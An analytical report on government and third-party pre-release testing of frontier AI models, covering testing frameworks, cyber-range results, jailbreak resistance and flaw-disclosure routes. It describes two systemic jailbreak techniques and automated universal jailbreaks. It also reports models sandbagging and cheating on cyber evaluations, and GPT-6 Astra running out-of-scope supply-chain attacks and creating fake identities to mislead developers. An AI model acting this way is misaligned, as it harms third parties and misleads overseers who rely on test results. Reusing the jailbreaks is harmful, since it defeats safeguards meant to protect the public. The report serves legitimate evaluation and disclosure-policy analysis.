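Officially, the agencies met their deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, quotes no text from the framework but reports that a White House official said it was complete and that talks on next steps had begun. On 4 August, officials went through it in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini, whose sources described who attended, calls the document the "current draft" and couldn't establish whether it was final.

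The White House decided to show the framework's details only to companies that might take part. In mid-October, when the framework had still not been released, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters a lot to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for most of the models it is best known for testing.

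Whether the framework covers a model matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall copies on other people's computers. If the framework leaves out open models, the government will get no early access to the models it can do least about later.

### Did the government ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6?

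On 26 June 2026, before the framework existed, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol is the most powerful. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that only about 20 companies could use them at first. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

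Altman was blunter in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying the company had been planning an open launch. His word alone would leave some doubt, because a developer might want to tell customers that its model is powerful enough to worry Washington. But Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which makes sense only if OpenAI had been waiting for one. OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

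OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which suggests that officials knew who the partners were but doesn't show that officials chose them. Neither side disclosed whether anyone had told OpenAI what would happen if it refused the request.

### Does voluntary testing stay voluntary?

Several commentators think that the American scheme is compulsory in practice. Their argument has four premises:

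1. Developers have to approach the government to learn whether a model is covered.
2. Taking part brings a commercial advantage.
3. Once most large developers take part, everyone else will expect it of the rest.
4. The government can hurt a company that refuses, and the companies know it.

If all of these are true, a developer that is free to refuse on paper won't do so.

Because the benchmark is secret, developers have to approach the government to find out whether a model is covered. Latham & Watkins tells developers of models with strong cyber abilities to expect to have to engage. Under the order, asking whether a model is covered and handing it over are separate steps, so a developer can stop after the first. But a company that refused access after the NSA had told it that its model was dangerous would look far worse than one that had never asked.

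The commercial advantage comes from the choice of partners. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, argues that the government's role in choosing who gets early access makes participation "a competitive asset", so that the incentives "do the coercing". Ropes & Gray thinks a tiered system may emerge in which some companies get the best models before their competitors. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article and the October list of open questions, worries about favouritism and imagines the administration giving one political party's committee early access before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this, but no published rule would prevent it.

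Developers can run partner programmes without the government. Mondaq reported that on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to its Mythos model from roughly 50 organisations to 200. If a company can arrange this outside the framework, joining gives it only a modest advantage.

The premise that courts and customers will expect developers to follow the framework is a prediction. Ropes & Gray writes that voluntary schemes with many members tend to become "de facto standards of care", the conduct that courts and customers expect from a careful company. WilmerHale thinks the order's terms may appear in government purchasing rules and private contracts. It also stresses that the order gives the government no veto and leaves the developer in control of its release date. A customer that insists on testing is a weaker constraint than a regulator, since the developer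 can sell to someone else. It would also be odd for a court to hold a company to a framework that the public can't read.

hightechir considers the possibility that the framework becomes irrelevant, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. So far the large companies have mostly cooperated. Google, for example, said in July that it had let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it and before the framework was finished.

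The argument rests mainly on the government's power to punish developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended public access to both models. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks later. Conner calls the export controls an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and notes that the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a supply chain risk.

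The episode is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for declining tests. The government acted on a report of a flaw in a released model, and Anthropic had not refused to be tested. Anthropic had been a CAISI partner since 2024 and had welcomed the executive order as "an important step", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

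When the US government took one developer's products off the market, other companies could see what it was able to do. Soon afterwards OpenAI, a competitor, gave up a launch it had planned. UK AISI also tests by consent, but the British government has used no comparable power against a developer, and Anthropic reportedly left the institute out before releasing Mythos 5.1. Two cases involving different companies can't prove much, but they are what we would expect if developers respond more to a government's power than to the wording of its scheme.

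"Licensing" still seems too strong a word. A company applying for a licence normally knows the conditions and can appeal, and no American law requires a developer to wait for approval. OpenAI is also a weak example of a victim, because on the day of the order it called for CAISI's pre-release tests to be compulsory for the most powerful models. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and self-interest, since such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

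### The White House Accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor would normally check whether a company's controls work rather than test its models by attacking them. OpenAI nevertheless counts its embedded assessments, which include some model testing, towards the accord.

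The Paris call of 9 November has more signatories and contains more specific promises about testing. President Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, in person and by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did four civil society organisations and ten companies. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord.

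The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit noted, though the US treasury secretary attended the meeting. Britain and Japan, which both have government testing institutes, also took part but were not among the first signatories.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with particular attention to cyber attacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of human control over AI systems. Developers promised to make it easier for "qualified independent experts" to evaluate their models. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository.

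A repository like that would be an improvement, because readers now often have only the developer's description of a test. How much it helps will depend on who decides which results are sensitive and which experts are qualified. If developers decide, they can exclude findings and experts they dislike.

Nothing yet forces anyone to keep these promises. The French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered UK AISI's expertise to the effort and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

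## What testers examine and what a result shows

Testers can examine three things about a model: what it can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A model that can break into a company's network may be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards stop every customer who tries to use it that way, while a weaker model with poor safeguards may do more damage. A model that refuses every criminal request may still attack a computer its user never mentioned.

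### Three kinds of test

Testers run **capability tests** to find the most a model can do. They switch off its safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of computing time. The result describes the model rather than the product customers get, but it still matters to the public because safeguards sometimes fail.

In a **safeguard test**, the protections stay on and the testers try to defeat them, something anyone with an account can attempt. The testers usually report the effort it took, such as the number of hours experts needed to find a universal jailbreak.

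**Propensity tests** examine what a model tends to do without being asked. Testers give it a task in a setting where it could break the rules, then watch whether it does. They need a full record of the model's actions and, preferably, its written reasoning. The developer's internal records are especially useful because they cover real work, which gave the model fewer cues that it was in a test.

| | Safeguards | Least access that works | What makes the test stronger |
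|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Off | A version without safeguards | Bigger computing budgets, further training of the model, more time |
| Safeguard test | On | Ordinary use | Seeing how the classifiers respond, knowing how the protections work |
| Propensity test | On or off | A realistic setting and a full record of actions | The model's reasoning, the developer's internal records |

OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with the two institutes lists cyber, chemical and biological abilities among the subjects that CAISI tests. Cyber results are usually the most detailed, partly because testers can clearly tell whether a model has taken control of a simulated network. They can't responsibly check a biological answer by making the pathogen, so they rely more on exam questions and partial tasks.

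Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports on UK AISI's first survey of its own results, from December 2025. UK AISI claimed that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and gave laypeople access to more advanced laboratory expertise. These results are worrying, but a person who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

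In October 2026 UK AISI published two more indirect biological tests. In one, it examined whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. Restricting access to such tools achieves little if an agent can recreate them. In the other, it studied open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but UK AISI warned that its effect might not last if someone trained the models further.

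### How much access, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With **black-box** access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. With **grey-box** access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can train it further on chosen data. With **white-box** access, the tester can inspect and alter all the model's internal workings.

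In this scheme, testers who can only question a model have black-box access, even if their version has no safeguards. Government testers who receive such a version may therefore have unusual privileges but no way to look inside the model, so their results depend heavily on which questions they think of. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers with deeper access found dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed.

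Developers have reasons to hesitate over giving testers this access, because a tester who sees a model's output probabilities can work out some details of its design, and one with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site.

Testers benefit from information about a model as well as access to it. A tester who knows what went into the training data can guess where to look for dangerous abilities, and one who has the developer's own test results can compare them with its own. Developers sometimes share much less. In one case, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR couldn't use it to find out why two results differed.

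Time limits the testers as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. They write that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, having to rely on existing methods and seldom being able to repeat a test that went wrong. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

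The paper combines depth, information and time into three levels and matches them to the code's three descriptions of appropriate access. Oddly, the least demanding level, black-box access with minimal information, matches what the code calls "best practice". Charnock and colleagues would use that level for minor updates and low-risk models. They would reserve white-box access for models with a large jump in ability, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result.

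### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced on 7 April 2026. The institute began with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

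Each exercise covers one skill. A real attacker has to combine many skills, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

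The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished six of its ten attempts. The model appears to have become twice as good in about a month.

Ten runs are too few to establish that. Suppose that a version has some fixed chance of finishing the range on each attempt. Three finishes in ten suggest a chance of about 30%, but a model with a chance of 15% or 50% could easily have got the same score. A 95% confidence interval expresses how wide the uncertainty is. Its lower end is the success rate at which three or more finishes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The exact calculation gives:

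- **April, 3 of 10:** about 7% to 65%
- **May, 6 of 10:** about 26% to 88%

A success rate of 45% fits both results, so the two versions may have been equally good. Intervals can overlap a little even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is a better test. If we dealt nine successes at random between two sets of ten runs, they would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so chance alone could explain the gap. UK AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

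The newer version also finished three of ten attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, and this is further evidence that it was better. The average number of steps is useful too, because a count of finished runs doesn't distinguish a model that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 2. The model probably did improve, but the scores of three and six are weak evidence of it. Small counts like these can also change between reports. UK AISI first credited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two finishes in ten on The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but in May credited it with three.

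However, a single genuine success shows that the ability exists, and the exact rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Even at 7%, the bottom of the April interval, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. UK AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

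A dangerous test result also doesn't mean that harm will follow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos. Its review mentions sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the tests were wrong, because GPT-5.5's customers got the model with its safeguards on.

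### A harder network, and a mistake in the set-up

In response to criticism that its ranges were too easy, UK AISI built Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to break in.

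On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short another, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

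Chance is much less of a worry here because twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of about 74% to 100%. This model would very probably beat the same cyber range most of the time, but it is uncertain how closely that range resembles a real company.

UK AISI had made a mistake in the set-up. It configured a router wrongly, and the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. They still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real network:

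- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team was watching or responding.
- The testers had turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The tests therefore show what the Astra models can do when they start inside a fairly well-protected network, but not whether they could have got that far by themselves. UK AISI plans separate tests starting outside and inside the next version of the range.

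Most of these differences made the attack easier, but the set-up may also have held the models back. UK AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it calls what it measured a minimum. The same result may therefore overstate the danger to a defended company and understate what the model could do with expert help.

Results can differ on another tester's hardest tasks. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra against real software and hardware, also with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. From UK AISI's result alone, we might think that GPT-6 Astra could break into almost anything.

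### How long the safeguards hold

Every system that UK AISI had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Md Raz, a researcher at New York University, told CyberScoop that commercial models seemed harder to jailbreak with each release.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result for its newest defences. Testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, although CNAS notes that they found narrower ones.

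If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is *e*^(−1,700*r*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ 1,700, or one discovery per 570 hours. At any higher rate, the testers would probably have found one, so we can treat this rate as an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

Even with a rate that low, a released model could be unsafe if many people attack it. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours trying, a rate of one discovery per 570 hours would produce about 18 discoveries, and the test result can't rule that out. A single discovery could be enough to make the model unsafe, because universal jailbreaks are easy to copy.

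The calculation also assumes that every hour is a fresh chance of success, but several testers who try the same idea learn little more than one tester. It further assumes that later attackers will be about as skilled as the testers and will use the same methods. If someone invents a better attack, the 1,700 hours of testing are a poor guide to how long the defences will last.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort are a poor measure of a safeguard's strength when a program can attack it around the clock. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to Anthropic's model card, the institute also got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours.

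If the true rate in those tests had been one discovery per 570 hours, testers would have made one within six hours only about 1% of the time. The comparison is loose because UK AISI was attacking different products, one of them from another developer. Anthropic's result was still an achievement against the attacks its testers knew about. Reporting such a result as "1,700 hours against these kinds of attack" would give readers a better idea of what they could rely on.

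### What Astra did without being asked

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested the model in a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install.) GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

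Some of the behaviour looked deceptive as well as aggressive. Astra created fake identities to mislead software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, though no live system was involved.

Judging a difference between percentages requires knowing how many runs produced them. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and more runs with the same percentages would make chance an even less likely explanation. Assuming equal numbers of runs, the evidence that Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in this setting is much stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview improved between April and May.

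Interpreting the behaviour is harder. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. A defender of Astra could say that the reply was ambiguous and that asking was better than not asking.

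To remove the ambiguity, UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside that list, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its out-of-scope attacks.

Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation, which UK AISI considers the test's main limitation. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model that recognises a simulation might attack freely because nobody will be hurt, or behave well because it expects to be watched. The institute thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Its own experience supports that view, since agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber exercises, which consisted of 122 runs.

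OpenAI's own alignment tests found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, since a model may break fewer rules across a wide range of situations but more in one kind of cyber exercise. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, so it was looking where problems had already occurred. OpenAI's average would be a better guide to everyday use, while UK AISI's figure would be a better guide to long security tasks with little supervision.

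Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A model's bad behaviour can also make a capability test unreliable. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to read the record of a successful run before they count it, and a short period of access may not leave enough time for this.

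### Why a failed attempt proves little

When a model completes an attack, testers learn that it can, but when it fails, they learn only that it didn't succeed for them, with their budget and tools. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous ability that testers miss, and UK AISI's work points to several ways this can happen.

The Cooling Tower range, for example, simulates an attack on a computer system that controls industrial equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April. UK AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network earlier in the range and never reached the part the range was supposed to test. A newer version finished the range a few weeks later.

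Bad luck can produce the same result. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, based on the same kind of 95% interval as before. Testers who give it only three or four attempts can rule out even less.

A small computing budget is another common reason that a test understates what a model can do. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. When UK AISI removed the limit, the model solved the remaining task on every attempt.

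Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But a result under the limit is useful mainly for measuring progress. Officials who want to know what a determined attacker could do with the model need the result without the limit.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. Testers with grey-box access can try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model further, while testers who can only question the model have fewer ways to tell deliberate failure from real inability.

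Testers can give up too early. If CAISI had stopped work on ChatGPT Agent a little sooner, it might have reported two flaws as harmless.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range are still informative because UK AISI gave newer models the same task and they succeeded, which shows that the range was solvable. A failure is also more informative when the testers had a large budget, the model's safeguards were off and somebody checked where each run went wrong. Testers with less than a week can seldom meet all these conditions.

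Even a careful result applies only to the version tested. UK AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model, even when the developer announces no new product. Developers often keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release. If the testers worked on an earlier version, the released model may be more capable than the one they tested. Its safeguards may also be stronger, in which case the report may describe a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

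Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate assessment misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, the April finding that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower would have expired as soon as Anthropic supplied the newer version.

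## Who reports a flaw, and to whom

A tester who finds a flaw in an AI model usually tells the developer first, because a contract requires it or because nobody else can repair the model. The law mostly applies after a model has done serious harm, when it requires the developer to report. Many findings, including working universal jailbreaks, never lead to such harm, and no law requires anyone to report most of them.

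### Five routes

| Route | Who has to report | By when | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester to developer | The tester, if its contract requires it | Whatever the contract sets | The developer's permission to test |
| Tester to government | Private testers have no general duty | No deadline | Very little; a confidentiality agreement may forbid it |
| Developer to government | Large developers, after serious incidents | From 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law | California exempts the reports from public records requests |
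| Developer to developer | Nobody | No deadline | An information-sharing agreement, for some companies |
| Outside researcher to developer | Nobody | No deadline | The developer's promise to respect good faith, if the flaw is in scope |

Testers under contract can reach a developer most easily, as UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI showed, but they can't make the developer act. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and others before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he and Rich Barton-Cooper, who also looks for jailbreaks, write that in Gleave's experience developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

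A government evaluator can pass a finding to other officials, within the limits of its agreement with the developer, while a private tester may have agreed not to. Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached US officials, but someone who had found the same flaw through a confidential bug bounty might have broken a contract by telling them.

Developers have promised governments more than the law requires. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it didn't define "quickly".

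Developers have little reason to warn one another about flaws, since doing so helps a competitor and means admitting a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them too.

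### How disclosure works in software

Software companies and security researchers spent decades arguing about when a researcher may publish a flaw. Vendors wanted silence, and researchers had learned that vendors often ignored flaws that nobody else knew about. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and records the affected version of the software and the steps that trigger it.
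2. The researcher tells the vendor privately. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can step in.
3. The vendor follows the recorded steps to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes a patch while everyone keeps quiet. This period is called an embargo.
5. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.
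6. The vendor releases the patch, the researcher publishes, and customers install the patch.

The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. The usual embargo is 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the same limit for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software, and allows 14 more days if the vendor is making progress.

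The deadline gives the researcher some power, because the vendor knows the flaw will become public whether or not it is fixed. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

### Where AI models don't fit

Coordinated disclosure assumes that one vendor is responsible for the flaw, that the vendor can reproduce it, and that a repair will eliminate it. All three assumptions can fail for AI models.

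A jailbreak often works on several companies' models because the companies train them in similar ways. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The first jailbreak asked a model to imagine a scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the model behaved as if it had no safeguards. The second asked the model how it should *not* reply to a request, then switched back and forth between forbidden and ordinary questions. The note lists eight affected services for the first jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and seven for the second. Each jailbreak worked on all of its listed services with almost identical wording.

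CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, which gave them 50, 38 and 17 days respectively to respond. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but the note has no entry showing whether or when anyone notified Microsoft. When only one vendor is involved, everyone knows when the embargo started. With several involved here, any company that repaired its model and discussed the repair early would have exposed the others.

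CERT/CC's note also includes only one vendor statement, from DeepSeek, although CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had made statements and changed their services. DeepSeek called the finding a "traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an architectural flaw. It also said that its model had hallucinated, or made up, the internal parameters it had appeared to reveal. The note marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also lists it among the affected services.

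That disagreement is partly about reproducing the flaw. Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a model may refuse a request four times and answer it the fifth. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, a developer that tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing only refusals (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and might then reasonably conclude that the report was wrong. The developer would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore gives a success rate and the number of attempts.

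The developer also needs to know exactly which system the researcher attacked. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and customers reach it through Anthropic's website, a direct connection or other companies' products. On most reporting forms, researchers are asked only for the model's name, according to Longpre and colleagues. Developers can also change a hosted model without customers noticing, so a flaw may disappear before anyone else can check it.

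Jailbreak repairs are also less final than software patches. A patch can remove the faulty line of code, but a developer usually repairs a jailbreak by training the model or its classifiers to recognise the attack, and an attacker can try to rephrase it. Anthropic's repair after Amazon's report blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, slow repairs are a reason to start early, and Google needs to hear about a jailbreak before it can start.

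Publication also serves a different purpose for hosted models than for conventional software. When a software vendor announces a patch, customers learn that they need to install it. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, so other developers whose models have the same weakness most need the details. The public mainly needs to know that the flaw existed and how long the repair took. A repair to an open model may never reach the copies already in use.

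### Bug bounties and Anthropic's open channel

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak may struggle to find anyone to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their security programmes. SpaceXAI's programme directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

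Anthropic treats biology and hacking very differently. Its standing bounty for biological jailbreaks pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and is run through HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for other organisations. Researchers must apply, and those accepted receive a set of harmful biological questions to try and free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), they may not disclose even a repaired jailbreak without the company's consent. OpenAI's bounty terms similarly require confidentiality for all prompts, findings and communications.

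The programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks is much more open. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne after the US government restricted Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

At the same time, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It has also drafted a scale for rating severity. The announcement set no deadline for replying to the researcher or completing a repair.

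Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure led Anthropic to open the hacking channel, since biological jailbreaks are at least as dangerous. A more charitable explanation is that a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon. This would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret for a long time, but not stopping a researcher from revealing, after the repair, that a jailbreak had existed and had taken six weeks to fix.

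The secrecy may also conflict with Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. A bounty participant who did this with a biological jailbreak might break the non-disclosure agreement.

### What protects the researcher

Searching for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things its terms of use forbid. Researchers want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who follow agreed rules. Many security programmes offer one, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them.

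Anthropic's security programme excludes jailbreaks but invites researchers to email them to the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far in saying that people outside the bounty have nowhere safe to report a dangerous jailbreak. Still, the protection is weak because Anthropic, which generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules, reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they have.

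Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. The policy may not cover someone who only gets a model to write something dangerous, and it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and that part of the order has no exception for researchers.

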